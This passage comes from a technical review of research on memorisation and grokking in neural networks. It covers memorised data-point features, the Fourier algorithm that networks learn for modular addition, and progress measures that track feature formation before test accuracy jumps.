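The revision does not change the findings at the two extremes. Networks with very few examples still arrange them in polygons, networks with very many still learn features, and repeated examples can still take the place of features. The effect on the bump in test loss is less clear, because the new argument is about training loss, and a network that fits its training set better may do better or worse on new data. The bump also occurred with four hidden dimensions, where training was more reliable, so poor optimisation in two dimensions is unlikely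 to be its only cause.

### Looking for data-point features elsewhere

Researchers usually don't know which features a trained network has, but they do know its training examples. Olah used this to look for memorised examples in a classifier of MNIST digits with 512 hidden neurons. An example in such a network probably activates some shared features even if the network has memorised it, so Olah searched for the direction v in which each example stands out most:

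D*ᵢ = maximum over v of (v · hᵢ)² / Σⱼ (v · hⱼ)²

Most digits had similar scores, but a few scored almost 100 times higher, and these tended to be oddly drawn. Olah leaned towards thinking the network had memorised these digits as special cases, but called the evidence far from conclusive.

Hobbhahn tested the score further in *More findings on maximal data dimension*. In the toy networks, the score followed the switch from memorising to generalising, as expected. On MNIST, strangely, the curve of scores and the ranking of the digits hardly changed between the random starting weights and the end of training. Weight decay had almost no effect, and the training digits that the network got wrong were spread across the whole range of scores.

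A high D* score is not by itself a sign of memorisation, because a network with random weights can produce one without having memorised anything. D* is the quantity statisticians call leverage, which measures how unusual a data point is compared with the others. This may explain the high scores, since an oddly drawn digit is unusual even before training starts.

In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) tried the original measures on a larger network, with four layers of 2,000 neurons. They trained it on a synthetic task, once with the correct labels and once with shuffled labels, which follow no rule and so can only be memorised. The dimensionality of examples did not differ between the two networks, though it should have if it were a general sign of memorisation.

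The dimensionality of features did differ in the first layer when there were 20,000 training examples. In the last layer, however, the network with shuffled labels had the pattern expected of learned features, with a few high values and the rest near zero. Its test loss was 6.4, against 0.0000002 for the other network. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to apply the toy model's measures to other networks. Their result is evidence against using the measures to detect memorisation in ordinary networks, but it does not contradict what Henighan and colleagues saw in the toy model.

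The best support comes from diffusion models, a common kind of image generator that turns random noise into a picture by repeatedly removing noise. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed a two-layer network that tries to restore images after random noise is added.

Zhang and colleagues considered a network with at least as many neurons as training images, where the images are negatively correlated with one another. They proved that if weight decay is weak enough, the training loss has a local minimum (a point that no small change to the weights improves) at which each image is stored in the weights of one neuron. They also proved that with many images in well-separated groups and far fewer neurons, there is a local minimum at which the weights capture how the images in each group vary. The proofs do not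 guarantee that training will reach either minimum, so they also trained such networks on photographs of faces. The weights of individual neurons looked like the photographs when there were five of them, and reflected general statistics of the faces when there were 10,000.

Here each memorised image has its own neuron, so the network has data-point features without superposition. The polygons therefore seem to result from having too little room, not from memorising itself. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network can memorise duplicated images while generalising on the rest of the data, which agrees with Jermyn's test of repeated examples.

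They then looked for the same signs in full-sized diffusion models. Memorised images activated a few neurons very strongly, while new images produced more even activations. A detector based on this difference caught 96% of 500 memorised images from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and wrongly flagged 1% of images that were not memorised. The detector measures only how uneven the activations are. To establish that these models have data-point features, researchers would also have to show that the strongly activated neurons respond to one training image and little else.

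## What features does a network use once it has learned modular addition?

A network that has learned modular addition usually represents each number by sines and cosines at certain frequencies, and adds two numbers by adding angles. These sines and cosines, called Fourier features, are its generalising features. Power and colleagues' circular plot was a sign of them but did not show how the network used the circle. Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the computation from the weights of a trained transformer in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023).

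Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using weight decay and 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It had 512 neurons and four attention heads, which move information between positions in the input. The network memorised the training pairs first and reached nearly 100% test accuracy after about 10,000 epochs. The features described below are from the finished network, although they began to form well before test accuracy rose.

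### Adding numbers by adding angles

If the numbers from 0 to p − 1 are spaced equally around a circle, like the hours on a clock, each number a has the angle 2πa/p. Adding two angles and ignoring full turns gives the angle of the sum modulo p. This also works if every angle is first multiplied by a whole number k, called the frequency. The angle of a is then wa, where w = 2πk/p.

The network's embedding, the table of weights that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention heads and neurons then multiply these values and combine the products:

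cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights give each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this last step is only a weighted sum. Because cos 0 = 1, the score is 1 if c is the correct answer and lower for every other answer. The network adds the scores from several frequencies.

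Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, which is 1. At frequency 1, the angle of 3 is 154.3 degrees and the angle of 5 is 257.1 degrees. The formulas give a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78 for the sum, which is an angle of 51.4 degrees, the position of the number 1. The possible answers score as follows:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
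| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.62. Different wrong answers score highest at each frequency, so adding the scores from all three gives the correct answer 3 and every wrong answer −0.5. Higher frequencies only repeat these scores, so frequency 4 gives the same scores as frequency 3.

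A single frequency is much less reliable when p is larger. Modulo 113, frequency 14 gives a score of 0.998 to an answer that is 8 too high, while the correct answer scores 1. A network could separate the two by making its weights very large, but weight decay penalizes large weights. Adding frequency 35 separates them easily, because the same wrong answer scores −0.990 at that frequency. An answer that is 16 too high still scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961), but its score at frequency 52 is clearly negative.

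### Waves in the weights

Nanda and colleagues looked for such waves with the Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of 113 numbers as a constant plus waves at 56 frequencies and gives the strength of each wave. A random list would contain all 56 frequencies, but the embedding contained only six with non-negligible strength. Later parts of the network made significant use of five of those six: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues call these the key frequencies.

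A ReLU neuron adds its inputs, so it can't directly multiply a sine by a cosine. An attention head can, because it multiplies the information from each position by an attention weight that also depends on the input. In two of the four heads, the attention weight and the information were both waves at the same frequency, so multiplying them gave the products that the formulas need. The other two heads seemed mainly to make the embedded waves larger.

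Most neurons also worked at a single frequency. For 433 of the 512, a formula made of sines, cosines and their products at one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation. The output weights of these neurons contained the same frequency. For example, the 44 neurons in the frequency-14 group affected the answer almost entirely through a sine and a cosine at frequency 14.

Ten directions in the space of the neurons' activations accounted for nearly all of their effect on the answer, one for the sine and one for the cosine of each key frequency w. Along each direction, sin(w(a + b)) or cos(w(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the activations. These directions are features in the sense used for the toy models, but each represents a quantity computed from both inputs together.

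### Removing frequencies

A network can contain a visible wave pattern without using it. The sixth frequency, for example, was clearly present in the embedding, but later parts of the network made little use of it. Nanda and colleagues therefore used ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network and measuring how its performance changes. Ablation gives stronger evidence than a visible wave because it tests whether the network's answers depend on the pattern.

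| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with the one-frequency formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the output | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions from the activations | 5.27 |

Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network did worse than guessing. Removing any one key frequency from the output also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not.

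When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the other frequencies had contributed only a little noise. This improvement made no practical difference, because the network already gave every correct answer a probability close to 1. Comparing this result with the effect of removing the key frequencies is more informative.

Removing enough frequencies might damage a network no matter which ones they were, so it helps to compare the chosen frequencies with random ones. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) makes this comparison for addition modulo 31. It ranks the frequencies by their strength in the first layer's weights, without using any data, and compares the effect of keeping or removing the strongest with the effect of doing the same to 20 random selections. Both networks tested relied on a small set of the strongest frequencies, though one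 relied on more of them than the other.

A feature that a network uses can look unimportant when it is removed alone, if other features can replace it. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, on addition modulo 113. The trained network used six frequencies. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Removing three lowered it to 87.3%, four to 28.3%, and all six to 0.9%, which is chance.

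Nanda and colleagues trained four more transformers from different random starting weights and found the same algorithm in each. Each network used three or four key frequencies, but the set differed from run to run. Ablation leaves some doubt about how a network combines its waves, and researchers have proposed competing interpretations of this step.

### How neurons cancel one another's errors

In a simpler network without attention, researchers can follow the whole computation neuron by neuron. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network with 512 ReLU neurons on the full addition table modulo 23. After training, each neuron had a single frequency w. Its input weight for the number n was proportional to cos(wn + φ), and its output weight for the answer c was proportional to cos(wc + ψ). The phases φ and ψ determine how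 far each wave is shifted.

The output phase ψ was always twice the input phase φ. To see why, suppose that a neuron squares the sum of its two input weights. (ReLU does something different, but squaring makes the algebra easier.) The result is:

(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))² = 2 cos²(w(a − b)/2) × (1 + cos(w(a + b) + 2φ))

Squaring has produced a wave in a + b, but shifted by 2φ. An output weight with the same shift cancels it. Multiplying by cos(wc + 2φ) gives the neuron's contribution to the score of c:

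cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

The first term in the brackets is the score from the Fourier algorithm. The other two are errors that depend on the neuron's phase. He and colleagues found that neurons with the same frequency had phases spread almost evenly around the circle. When the network adds up many such neurons, the errors cancel, while the first term builds up because it is the same in all of them. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, in which each neuron is unreliable but the total is right.

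The factor in front of the brackets does not cancel, because it depends only on a, b and the frequency. He et al. proved that if squaring neurons cover all frequencies equally and their phases are balanced, then, up to a constant multiplier, every answer starts with a score of −1, the correct answer a + b gains p/2, and the answers 2a and 2b gain p/4 each. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the correct answer, 1, scores 2.5. The answers 6 (2 × 3) and 3 (2 × 5 modulo 7) score 0.75, and the rest score −1. The correct answer always scores highest, and larger weights increase its margin.

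These false peaks occur because the network applies the same weights to both inputs. If a and b have separate input weights, the two input phases can differ, and the false peaks can also cancel.

He and colleagues tested whether an analysis based on squaring applies to a ReLU network by changing the activation function after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they replaced ReLU with x², x⁴ or the absolute value of x. With x or x³, it fell to about 4%, which is chance. The trained network needs the part of its activation function that treats positive and negative inputs alike, and squaring has this part too. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves directly for ReLU that if each neuron has random input phases and an output phase equal to their sum, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

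To measure the benefit of varied frequencies and phases, He and colleagues set the weights of 128 neurons by hand, keeping the size of the weights fixed. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.03 with four, and almost zero with the full set. When the phases covered only a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, even though the neurons used every frequency.

### How a neuron gets its frequency

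Before training, a neuron's weights are random and contain every frequency in some amount. He and colleagues studied how one frequency comes to dominate. For each frequency in a neuron, let α be its strength in the input weights, β its strength in the output weights, and D = 2φ − ψ the difference between its current phases and the doubled-phase pattern. While all the weights are small and the neurons square their inputs, the strengths change approximately as follows:

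rate of change of α = 2pαβ cos D

rate of change of β = pα² cos D

Training also moves D towards zero. A frequency with a small D grows quickly, while one with D near 180 degrees shrinks at first. The equations for one frequency do not involve any other, so at this stage the frequencies don't affect one another's growth, though one outgrows the rest.

The strengths appear as products, so a frequency that is already strong grows faster. Suppose two frequencies both have D = 0 and the same ratio of α to β, but one starts at 1.1 and the other at 1. By the time the stronger one has grown a hundredfold to 110, the weaker one has reached only 10. A small difference in the random starting weights can therefore decide which frequency the neuron ends up with.

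He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism. They proved that if all frequencies start with equal strength, the one with the smallest phase difference very probably wins. In their experiments with fully random weights, the winner typically started with fairly high strength and a small phase difference. Different frequencies win in different neurons, which gives the network the variety it needs for its errors to cancel.

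A follow-up by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, extends the result from modular addition to any finite group, including the permutations that Power and colleagues used. Irreducible representations, the basic ways of representing a group's elements as matrices, take the place of frequencies. The paper proves that, in a simplified model of training with squaring neurons and the complete table of answers, each neuron settles on one irreducible representation with probability 1.

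ReLU neurons do not have this guarantee. He and colleagues found that they pick up small amounts of other frequencies, mostly multiples of the main one. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) proved that a network with only one ReLU neuron can fail to select any frequency. If the neuron starts out active for just one entry in the table, it can either switch off permanently or keep growing while it stores only that entry, depending on the other weights. In the second case, its weights contain all frequencies equally, and the neuron has a data-point feature instead of a Fourier feature.

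Both outcomes have a nonzero chance of occurring when the starting weights are random, but they are probably rare, since a neuron with random weights is active for about half of the table on average. Memana's networks also had no weight decay, and one neuron could not have learned the whole table. The counterexample rules out a universal law for ReLU neurons, but it does not conflict with the patterns in large trained networks.

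### Why training favours waves

A network can solve modular addition without using waves. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that works as a lookup table, with two squaring neurons for each pair of inputs. The two neurons' outputs cancel unless the network's inputs are that pair. For addition modulo 71, the network needs 10,082 neurons and is always correct, but each neuron's weights contain all frequencies equally. Accuracy alone therefore can't explain why training produces waves.

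Morwani and colleagues base their explanation on the margin. For one example, the margin is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer. For a whole dataset, it is the smallest margin of any example. Doubling every weight in a network of squaring neurons multiplies its scores and margin by eight, so margins should be compared between networks with the same total weight size. The maximum-margin network has the largest dataset margin for a given weight size.

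Training with a small penalty on large weights tends towards such networks. A larger margin lowers the loss, and the penalty favours networks that achieve the margin with smaller weights. Wei and colleagues proved in 2019 that, as the penalty shrinks to zero, the networks with the lowest possible total of loss and penalty have margins that approach the maximum. Morwani and colleagues relied on this theorem.

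A neuron with limited weights contributes most to the margin when it uses a single frequency. Morwani and colleagues showed that a neuron's average contribution to the margin is a sum over frequencies. When the phases match, each frequency contributes the product of three strengths, one for each input and one for the output. The penalty limits the sum of the squared strengths. If a neuron splits that sum equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to about 0.71 of its single-frequency value, and each product falls to the cube of that, about 0.35. The two products add up to about 0.71, compared with 1 for a single frequency.

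This argument applies to individual neurons, but the margin of the whole network depends on its worst example. With only one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one, as in the example with p = 7. A maximum-margin network therefore combines neurons of different frequencies so that all wrong answers have equal scores. Morwani and colleagues proved that if the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every maximum-margin solution has one frequency per neuron and uses every frequency at least once. Each neuron's output phase is the sum of its two input phases. When both inputs share their weights, this sum is the doubled phase that He and colleagues found.

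The proof makes several assumptions that differ from ordinary training:

- The neurons square their inputs instead of using ReLU.
- The penalty uses an unusual measure of weight size, and the result holds only in the limit where the penalty becomes vanishingly small.
- Training finds the best possible solution.
- The training set is the complete table, so there are no unseen examples. The theorem therefore cannot explain by itself why a network generalises from part of the table, or why it takes so long to do so.

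Morwani and colleagues' experiments suggest that the first two assumptions are not critical. In a network with squaring neurons and the unusual penalty, trained on addition modulo 71, almost all of each neuron's input strength was at one frequency. With ReLU and a standard penalty, the share was around 90%. He and colleagues also weakened the third assumption by showing that, while the weights are still small, reducing the usual loss is approximately the same as increasing the average margin. Training therefore favours these features from the start, even if it never reaches the best possible solution.

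In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended the proof to sums of more than two numbers. The proof requires four times as many neurons for each additional number. They trained a network with the required 2,944 neurons to add four numbers modulo 47. Nearly every neuron had a single frequency, and the network used all 23 frequencies. Kernel machines, which predict from similarities between examples and have no neurons, can learn similar features, so the structure of addition itself probably plays a large part in determining them.

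The theorem gives a good reason for each neuron to specialise in one frequency, but it is less successful at predicting how many frequencies the whole network uses. Modulo 113, a maximum-margin network would use all 56 frequencies, but Nanda and colleagues' transformers used three to five, and Rangamani's recurrent networks used six to eight. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that in earlier research, simple networks without attention used all the frequencies, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. Rangamani left the cause of this difference as an open question.

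## Do the features form before test accuracy jumps?

In modular addition, Fourier features start to form thousands of epochs before test accuracy rises. Researchers have found similar early progress in several other tasks, but in at least one task they looked for it and found none.

A half-formed feature may not change which answer gets the highest score, so test accuracy cannot show whether features form before accuracy jumps. Researchers therefore use progress measures, quantities that change smoothly during training while test accuracy stays flat.

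### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues built two progress measures from the five key frequencies in their finished transformer. They then measured how much the network had relied on those frequencies at earlier points in training.

For each possible answer, the network produces a table of 12,769 scores, one for each pair of inputs. The Fourier transform splits this table into 12,769 waves. Restricted loss is the network's loss after removing all of these waves except a constant and 20 waves at the key frequencies (four products of sines and cosines for each frequency). These are too few to encode separate answers for thousands of unrelated pairs, so a low restricted loss means that the network contains a working version of the general rule.

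Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing only the five key frequencies. Memorised answers follow no simple pattern, so they should be spread across all the frequencies. Excluded loss should therefore be low while the network relies on memorised answers, and rise as it comes to rely on the Fourier algorithm for the same examples.

If the features formed suddenly when test accuracy jumped, restricted loss would stay high and excluded loss low until then. If they formed gradually, restricted loss would fall and excluded loss would rise during the long plateau, while the ordinary training and test losses barely moved.

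### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

The results matched gradual formation, and Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases:

| | Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Stays low | Stays low |
| Test loss | High | High | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
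| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |

The jump in test accuracy came during cleanup, after the network had built the Fourier circuit. The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation, then sharply during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues took this as a sign that weight decay drives both phases. The Fourier circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so once the circuit works, weight decay removes the memorised answers.

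Gradual changes in the network can produce a sudden jump in test accuracy. Suppose that for an unseen pair, the Fourier circuit scores the correct answer 4 points above some wrong answer, but leftovers from memorisation give the wrong answer 6 extra points, so the network gets the pair wrong. Once cleanup has gradually reduced those 6 points to 3, the network gets it right. If this happens for many test pairs at about the same time, accuracy jumps.

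The features were still forming when test accuracy began to jump. During cleanup, the embedding and the output weights became much more concentrated on a few frequencies, and restricted loss continued to fall. Nanda and colleagues found similar phases in other small transformers they trained.

### A noisy Fourier solution during memorisation

He and colleagues describe an earlier start. To study grokking, they trained their two-layer ReLU network on three-quarters of the 529 pairs in the addition table modulo 23, with weight decay. They tracked how far each neuron's weights were concentrated on few frequencies, using the inverse participation ratio. If a neuron's weights have Fourier coefficients v₁, v₂ and so on, this is:

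IPR = Σ vᵢ⁴ / (Σ vᵢ²)²

The ratio is 1 if only one coefficient is nonzero, and 1/n if n coefficients are equally strong. A neuron with a sine and a cosine of equal strength at one frequency scores 1/2.

The ratio rose considerably while the network was memorising. By the end of that stage, at about step 2,200, one frequency had begun to stand out in each neuron, though others were present in smaller amounts. This perturbed Fourier solution, as He and colleagues call it, fitted all the training pairs but failed on every test pair that the network had not seen in either order.

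Test accuracy was nevertheless about 70% at this point. The network adds its two inputs before processing them, so a + b and b + a produce the same output, and about three-quarters of the test pairs had their mirror image in the training set. Because of this symmetry, the network first memorised the training pairs whose mirror images were also in the training set, and for a while it got all the other training pairs wrong.

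Generalisation to the remaining pairs came in two stages. Until about step 10,000, each neuron's strongest frequency kept growing while weight decay pruned the others, and test loss dropped sharply. After that, training loss was close to zero and weight decay was the main influence. It slowly removed the remaining noise, and test accuracy rose gradually to 100%.

The two accounts differ on when the features appear. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the key frequencies played no part in memorisation, and the Fourier circuit formed later and replaced the memorised answers. In He and colleagues' network, memorising the training pairs already produced noisy Fourier features, and removing the noise was enough for the network to generalise.

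They also differ on the size of the weights. When test loss dropped, the weights were shrinking in the transformer but still growing in the two-layer network, where they shrank only in the last stage.

The experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference explains the disagreement. He and colleagues used a simpler network and a smaller prime than Nanda and colleagues, and trained on a much larger share of the table (75% against 30%), which gives the network more evidence for the rule from the start. The measures also differ. Restricted loss depends on the whole network's answers, which can be wrong even if most neurons already have one main frequency. Nanda and colleagues also measured how concentrated the weights were and found little change during memorisation, but they measured whole layers at once. If each neuron has a single frequency but the frequency varies between neurons,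 the inverse participation ratio is high and a whole-layer measure is low. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the choice of measure.

### Tracking the encoder and the readout separately

Restricted loss and the Fourier version of the inverse participation ratio are useful only if researchers know that the network uses waves. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) looked for early progress with measures that do not assume a particular algorithm. They split each network into a readout and an encoder, which is everything before the readout.

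The experiments used transformers and simpler networks without attention, trained on addition modulo 113, products of permutations in S5, and sparse parity. In sparse parity, each input is a list of 40 values of +1 or −1, and the answer depends on whether the number of −1s in three particular positions is odd or even. The network has to learn which three positions matter.

Their main measure of the encoder is the critical dimension. All the inputs with the same correct answer form a cloud of points in the space of the encoder's activations. Chou and colleagues project the clouds for two answers onto a random subspace of n dimensions and check whether a flat boundary can still separate them. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest n for which this works at least half the time. More exactly, if the encoder has N dimensions and p(n) is the probability that the clouds can still be separated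 in n of them, then:

N_crit = Σ (1 − p(n)), summed from n = 1 to N

A low critical dimension means that the clouds are well separated from most angles, not only the best one. Suppose two clouds in a plane have centres 4 units apart and a standard deviation of 1 along the line between them. The best boundary classifies about 98% of points correctly, whatever the standard deviation perpendicular to that line. If both clouds are projected onto a line at 60 degrees to the first, the best accuracy is still 97% when that perpendicular standard deviation is 0.2, but falls to 59% when it is 5.

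Such differences don't always show up in test accuracy. Chou and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with networks trained at five levels between lazy and rich. The networks had almost the same test accuracy, but ranking them by critical dimension put all five in the correct order.

In the grokking experiments, the critical dimension fell gradually throughout training. Depending on the task and the network, roughly 20% to 80% of the total fall on training examples came before test accuracy jumped, compared with 5% to 50% on test examples. Chou and colleagues counted the jump as starting when test accuracy passed 5% of its final maximum, or 60% accuracy in the parity task, where guessing is right half the time. This early cutoff keeps most of the jump out of these figures.

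The figures for training examples are weaker evidence, because a network has to separate those examples by answer to memorise them, and it does so before the jump. The test figures are more informative because they show that unseen examples were becoming easier to separate while the network still got most of them wrong. This counts against a strict version of the theory that grokking is a switch from lazy to rich training, in which the features would hardly change before the jump. But where only 5% of the fall came early, nearly all of the improvement came during or after the jump.

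The sample was also small, with three runs for each combination of task and network. Only one of the three transformer runs on sparse parity clearly grokked.

### Is the readout biased towards the training examples?

Chou and colleagues argue that the readout adapts to the training examples faster than the encoder learns features that generalise. Their evidence comes from kernel alignment, a measure that compares every pair of examples. It is high when examples with the same answer have similar activations and examples with different answers do not.

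Chou and colleagues proved that the unnormalised form of the alignment measure is proportional to how fast a readout's loss falls at the start of training, under simplifying assumptions that include a frozen encoder and a readout that starts from zero.

Before test accuracy jumped, alignment was much higher for training examples than for test examples. In the run that Chou and colleagues show in most detail, on permutations, this gap peaked at about the time the network finished memorising and shrank towards zero as the network generalised. They conclude that the readout's updates favoured the training examples during the plateau.

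But they calculate alignment from the encoder's activations and never use the readout's weights. The gap therefore directly shows that the encoder arranged the training examples better than the test examples. This may well have biased the readout, but the encoder could also have done much of the memorising itself. The evidence that the encoder improves gradually is stronger than the evidence that the readout holds generalisation back.

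The comparison with networks that did not grok has a similar weakness. Those networks had a much smaller alignment gap, but in five of the six comparisons they also had more training data, which would probably narrow the gap anyway. Only the transformers trained on addition had the same amount of data in both conditions.

### A disputed case of grokking on MNIST

Networks sometimes generalise late without making slow, hidden progress first. In 2022, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking on the MNIST digits by training a network on only 1,000 images, from unusually large starting weights. Chou and colleagues repeated the experiment with starting weights six times their normal size and concluded that this case of grokking is spurious.

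The researchers relied partly on a linear probe, a new readout trained on the activations of a frozen encoder. The probe learns from the same training examples as the network, and its test accuracy measures how much useful information a well-fitted readout could get from the encoder.

Before the late rise in test accuracy, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, so training was making the encoder worse. In the arithmetic tasks, the encoder had improved during the plateau. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe, which suggests that the network's readout was overfitting.

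Chou and colleagues also point out that the network reached a test accuracy of only about 80%, while a support-vector machine, an older type of classifier, can reach nearly 98% "on the same task". This comparison may be unfair, because the network had 1,000 training images and Chou and colleagues do not state how many the support-vector machine had. Such classifiers typically reach 98% when trained on all 60,000 images, and they do worse with 1,000. Some of the 18-point difference could therefore come from the amount of data rather than from faulty training.

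When Chou and colleagues used normal starting weights and 10,000 images, both the delay and the signs of damage disappeared. Because they changed the weights and the amount of data at the same time, the result does not show which one caused the problem.

The measurements of the encoder are the best support for the verdict because they do not depend on either comparison. Test accuracy did rise long after the network had fitted its training data, so whether "spurious" is the right word depends on the definition of grokking. The case shows that different processes inside a network can produce the same test curve.

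### A classifier with no visible progress

*Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) reports a task in which the main feature did not seem to develop at all during the plateau. The task uses the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet in which each point on a grid has a spin that points up or down. At low temperatures most spins line up with their neighbours, and at high temperatures they point in random directions.

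The team trained a small image classifier on 300 grids of 16 × 16 spins to tell ordered grids from disordered ones. Large starting weights produced a long delay between fitting the training data and generalising. About a tenth of the training grids were so close to the boundary between order and disorder that no physical property could be used to classify them reliably, so the network had to memorise some of them to get them all right.

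The feature that the finished network used was the energy of the grid:

E = −Σ σᵢσⱼ, summed over neighbouring points i and j

Each σ is +1 or −1, so the energy is low when neighbouring spins agree. Manning-Coe and colleagues measured how strongly the neurons in each layer correlated with the energy during training. The correlation stayed roughly constant in every layer throughout the plateau and improved only when the network began to generalise.

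They also trained a network on addition modulo 113, and the inverse participation ratio rose throughout the plateau. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' finding that the features form gradually. In both tasks, the main feature kept improving well after accuracy and loss levelled off.

The direction in which the weights moved suggests why the tasks differ. Weight decay alone would move all of a network's weights straight towards zero. Manning-Coe and colleagues compared the weights' movement in each stretch of training with that direction, counting weights more if they affect the output more. Early in the plateau, the Ising network moved almost directly towards zero. Shrinking all the weights together barely changes what each neuron responds to, so the features had little opportunity to develop. The network that learned addition moved much less directly towards zero.

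The team chose the correlation with energy by hand, so it could miss other kinds of progress, such as a change in how the neurons work together. The movement of the weights makes such an oversight less likely, because measuring it doesn't require guessing the right feature.

### How the choice of measure affects the timing

A progress measure can also stay flat because researchers are looking for the wrong pattern. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, trained 60 transformers on multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113. For each hidden neuron, the measure averages the activation over all inputs with the same answer and finds the strongest frequency in those averages. It then counts how many neurons share the same strongest frequency.

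A frequency depends on the order in which the answers are listed. Multiplying powers of one number means adding their exponents, so the network's waves look regular when the answers are listed as successive powers of that number and scrambled when they are in numerical order.

The difference was large enough to reverse the conclusion. Sivasankar counted a shared frequency as present once the measure passed a fixed threshold and stayed above it for 500 steps. Modulo 97, the two orders gave these results for the same 20 networks:

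| | Order of powers | Numerical order |
|---|---|---|
| Networks in which a shared frequency appeared | 19 | 11 |
| Networks in which it appeared before generalisation | 17 | 1 |
| Average timing | 1,237 steps before | 1,327 steps after |

A researcher who used numerical order would have concluded that the structure usually forms after the network generalises. Part of the difference comes from the fixed threshold, because untrained networks already score higher when the answers are in order of powers. When Sivasankar instead required each score to rise by the same amount from its starting level, the order of powers still gave the earliest signal in at least 16 of the 20 networks for every prime.

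However, an early signal is weak evidence that a circuit has formed. Sivasankar also trained networks on six other tasks, and in all 179 runs that grokked, the network memorised its training set before it generalised. On average, memorisation came even earlier than the shared frequency. Many things happen before a network generalises, and most of them may have nothing to do with the circuit it ends up using. An earlier version of the paper called the shared frequency a cause and a predictor of grokking, but Sivasankar withdrew both claims.

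### Predicting the jump

A predictive measure would have to show in advance whether a network will generalise, and roughly when. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot do this. Restricted and excluded loss also depend on the key frequencies, which they needed the finished network to find, so these measures can describe a jump only after it has happened.

Knowing which pattern to look for is not enough to predict when a network will generalise. In Sivasankar's experiments, when neurons came to share a frequency had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with when the network generalised. The critical dimension can be measured without knowing the algorithm, but Chou and colleagues used it to diagnose how training was going, not to predict when the network would generalise.

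Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, did attempt a forecast without assuming an algorithm. Their measure, spectral entropy, describes how evenly the activations just before the readout vary across the available dimensions. If there are d perpendicular directions and pₖ is the share of the total variance along direction k, then:

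H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log d

Spectral entropy is 1 if the variance is spread evenly over every direction, and 0 if it all lies along one. In a layer with 128 dimensions, an even spread over 16 of them gives 0.57. A falling value means the activations are concentrating in fewer directions, as might happen when the network replaces many memorised answers with a few features. In five runs on modular arithmetic, entropy fell as Fourier structure grew, with an average correlation of −0.82.

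Truong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on three modular arithmetic tasks, with ten different random starts. In every run, entropy fell below about 0.61 before test accuracy reached 99%, on average 1,020 steps earlier. Ten out of ten is still compatible with this order occurring in as few as 69% of runs. Since 99% accuracy marks the end of the jump, some of those 1,020 steps may also come after test accuracy has started to rise.

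They also fitted a formula for the number of steps remaining, where H* is the threshold and C₁ and C₂ are constants:

steps remaining = C₁(H − H*)^1.65 + C₂

This gave forecasts an average of 12,370 steps ahead, but with a 95% margin of 6,000 steps either way. The formula accounted for 54% of the variation in the remaining time.

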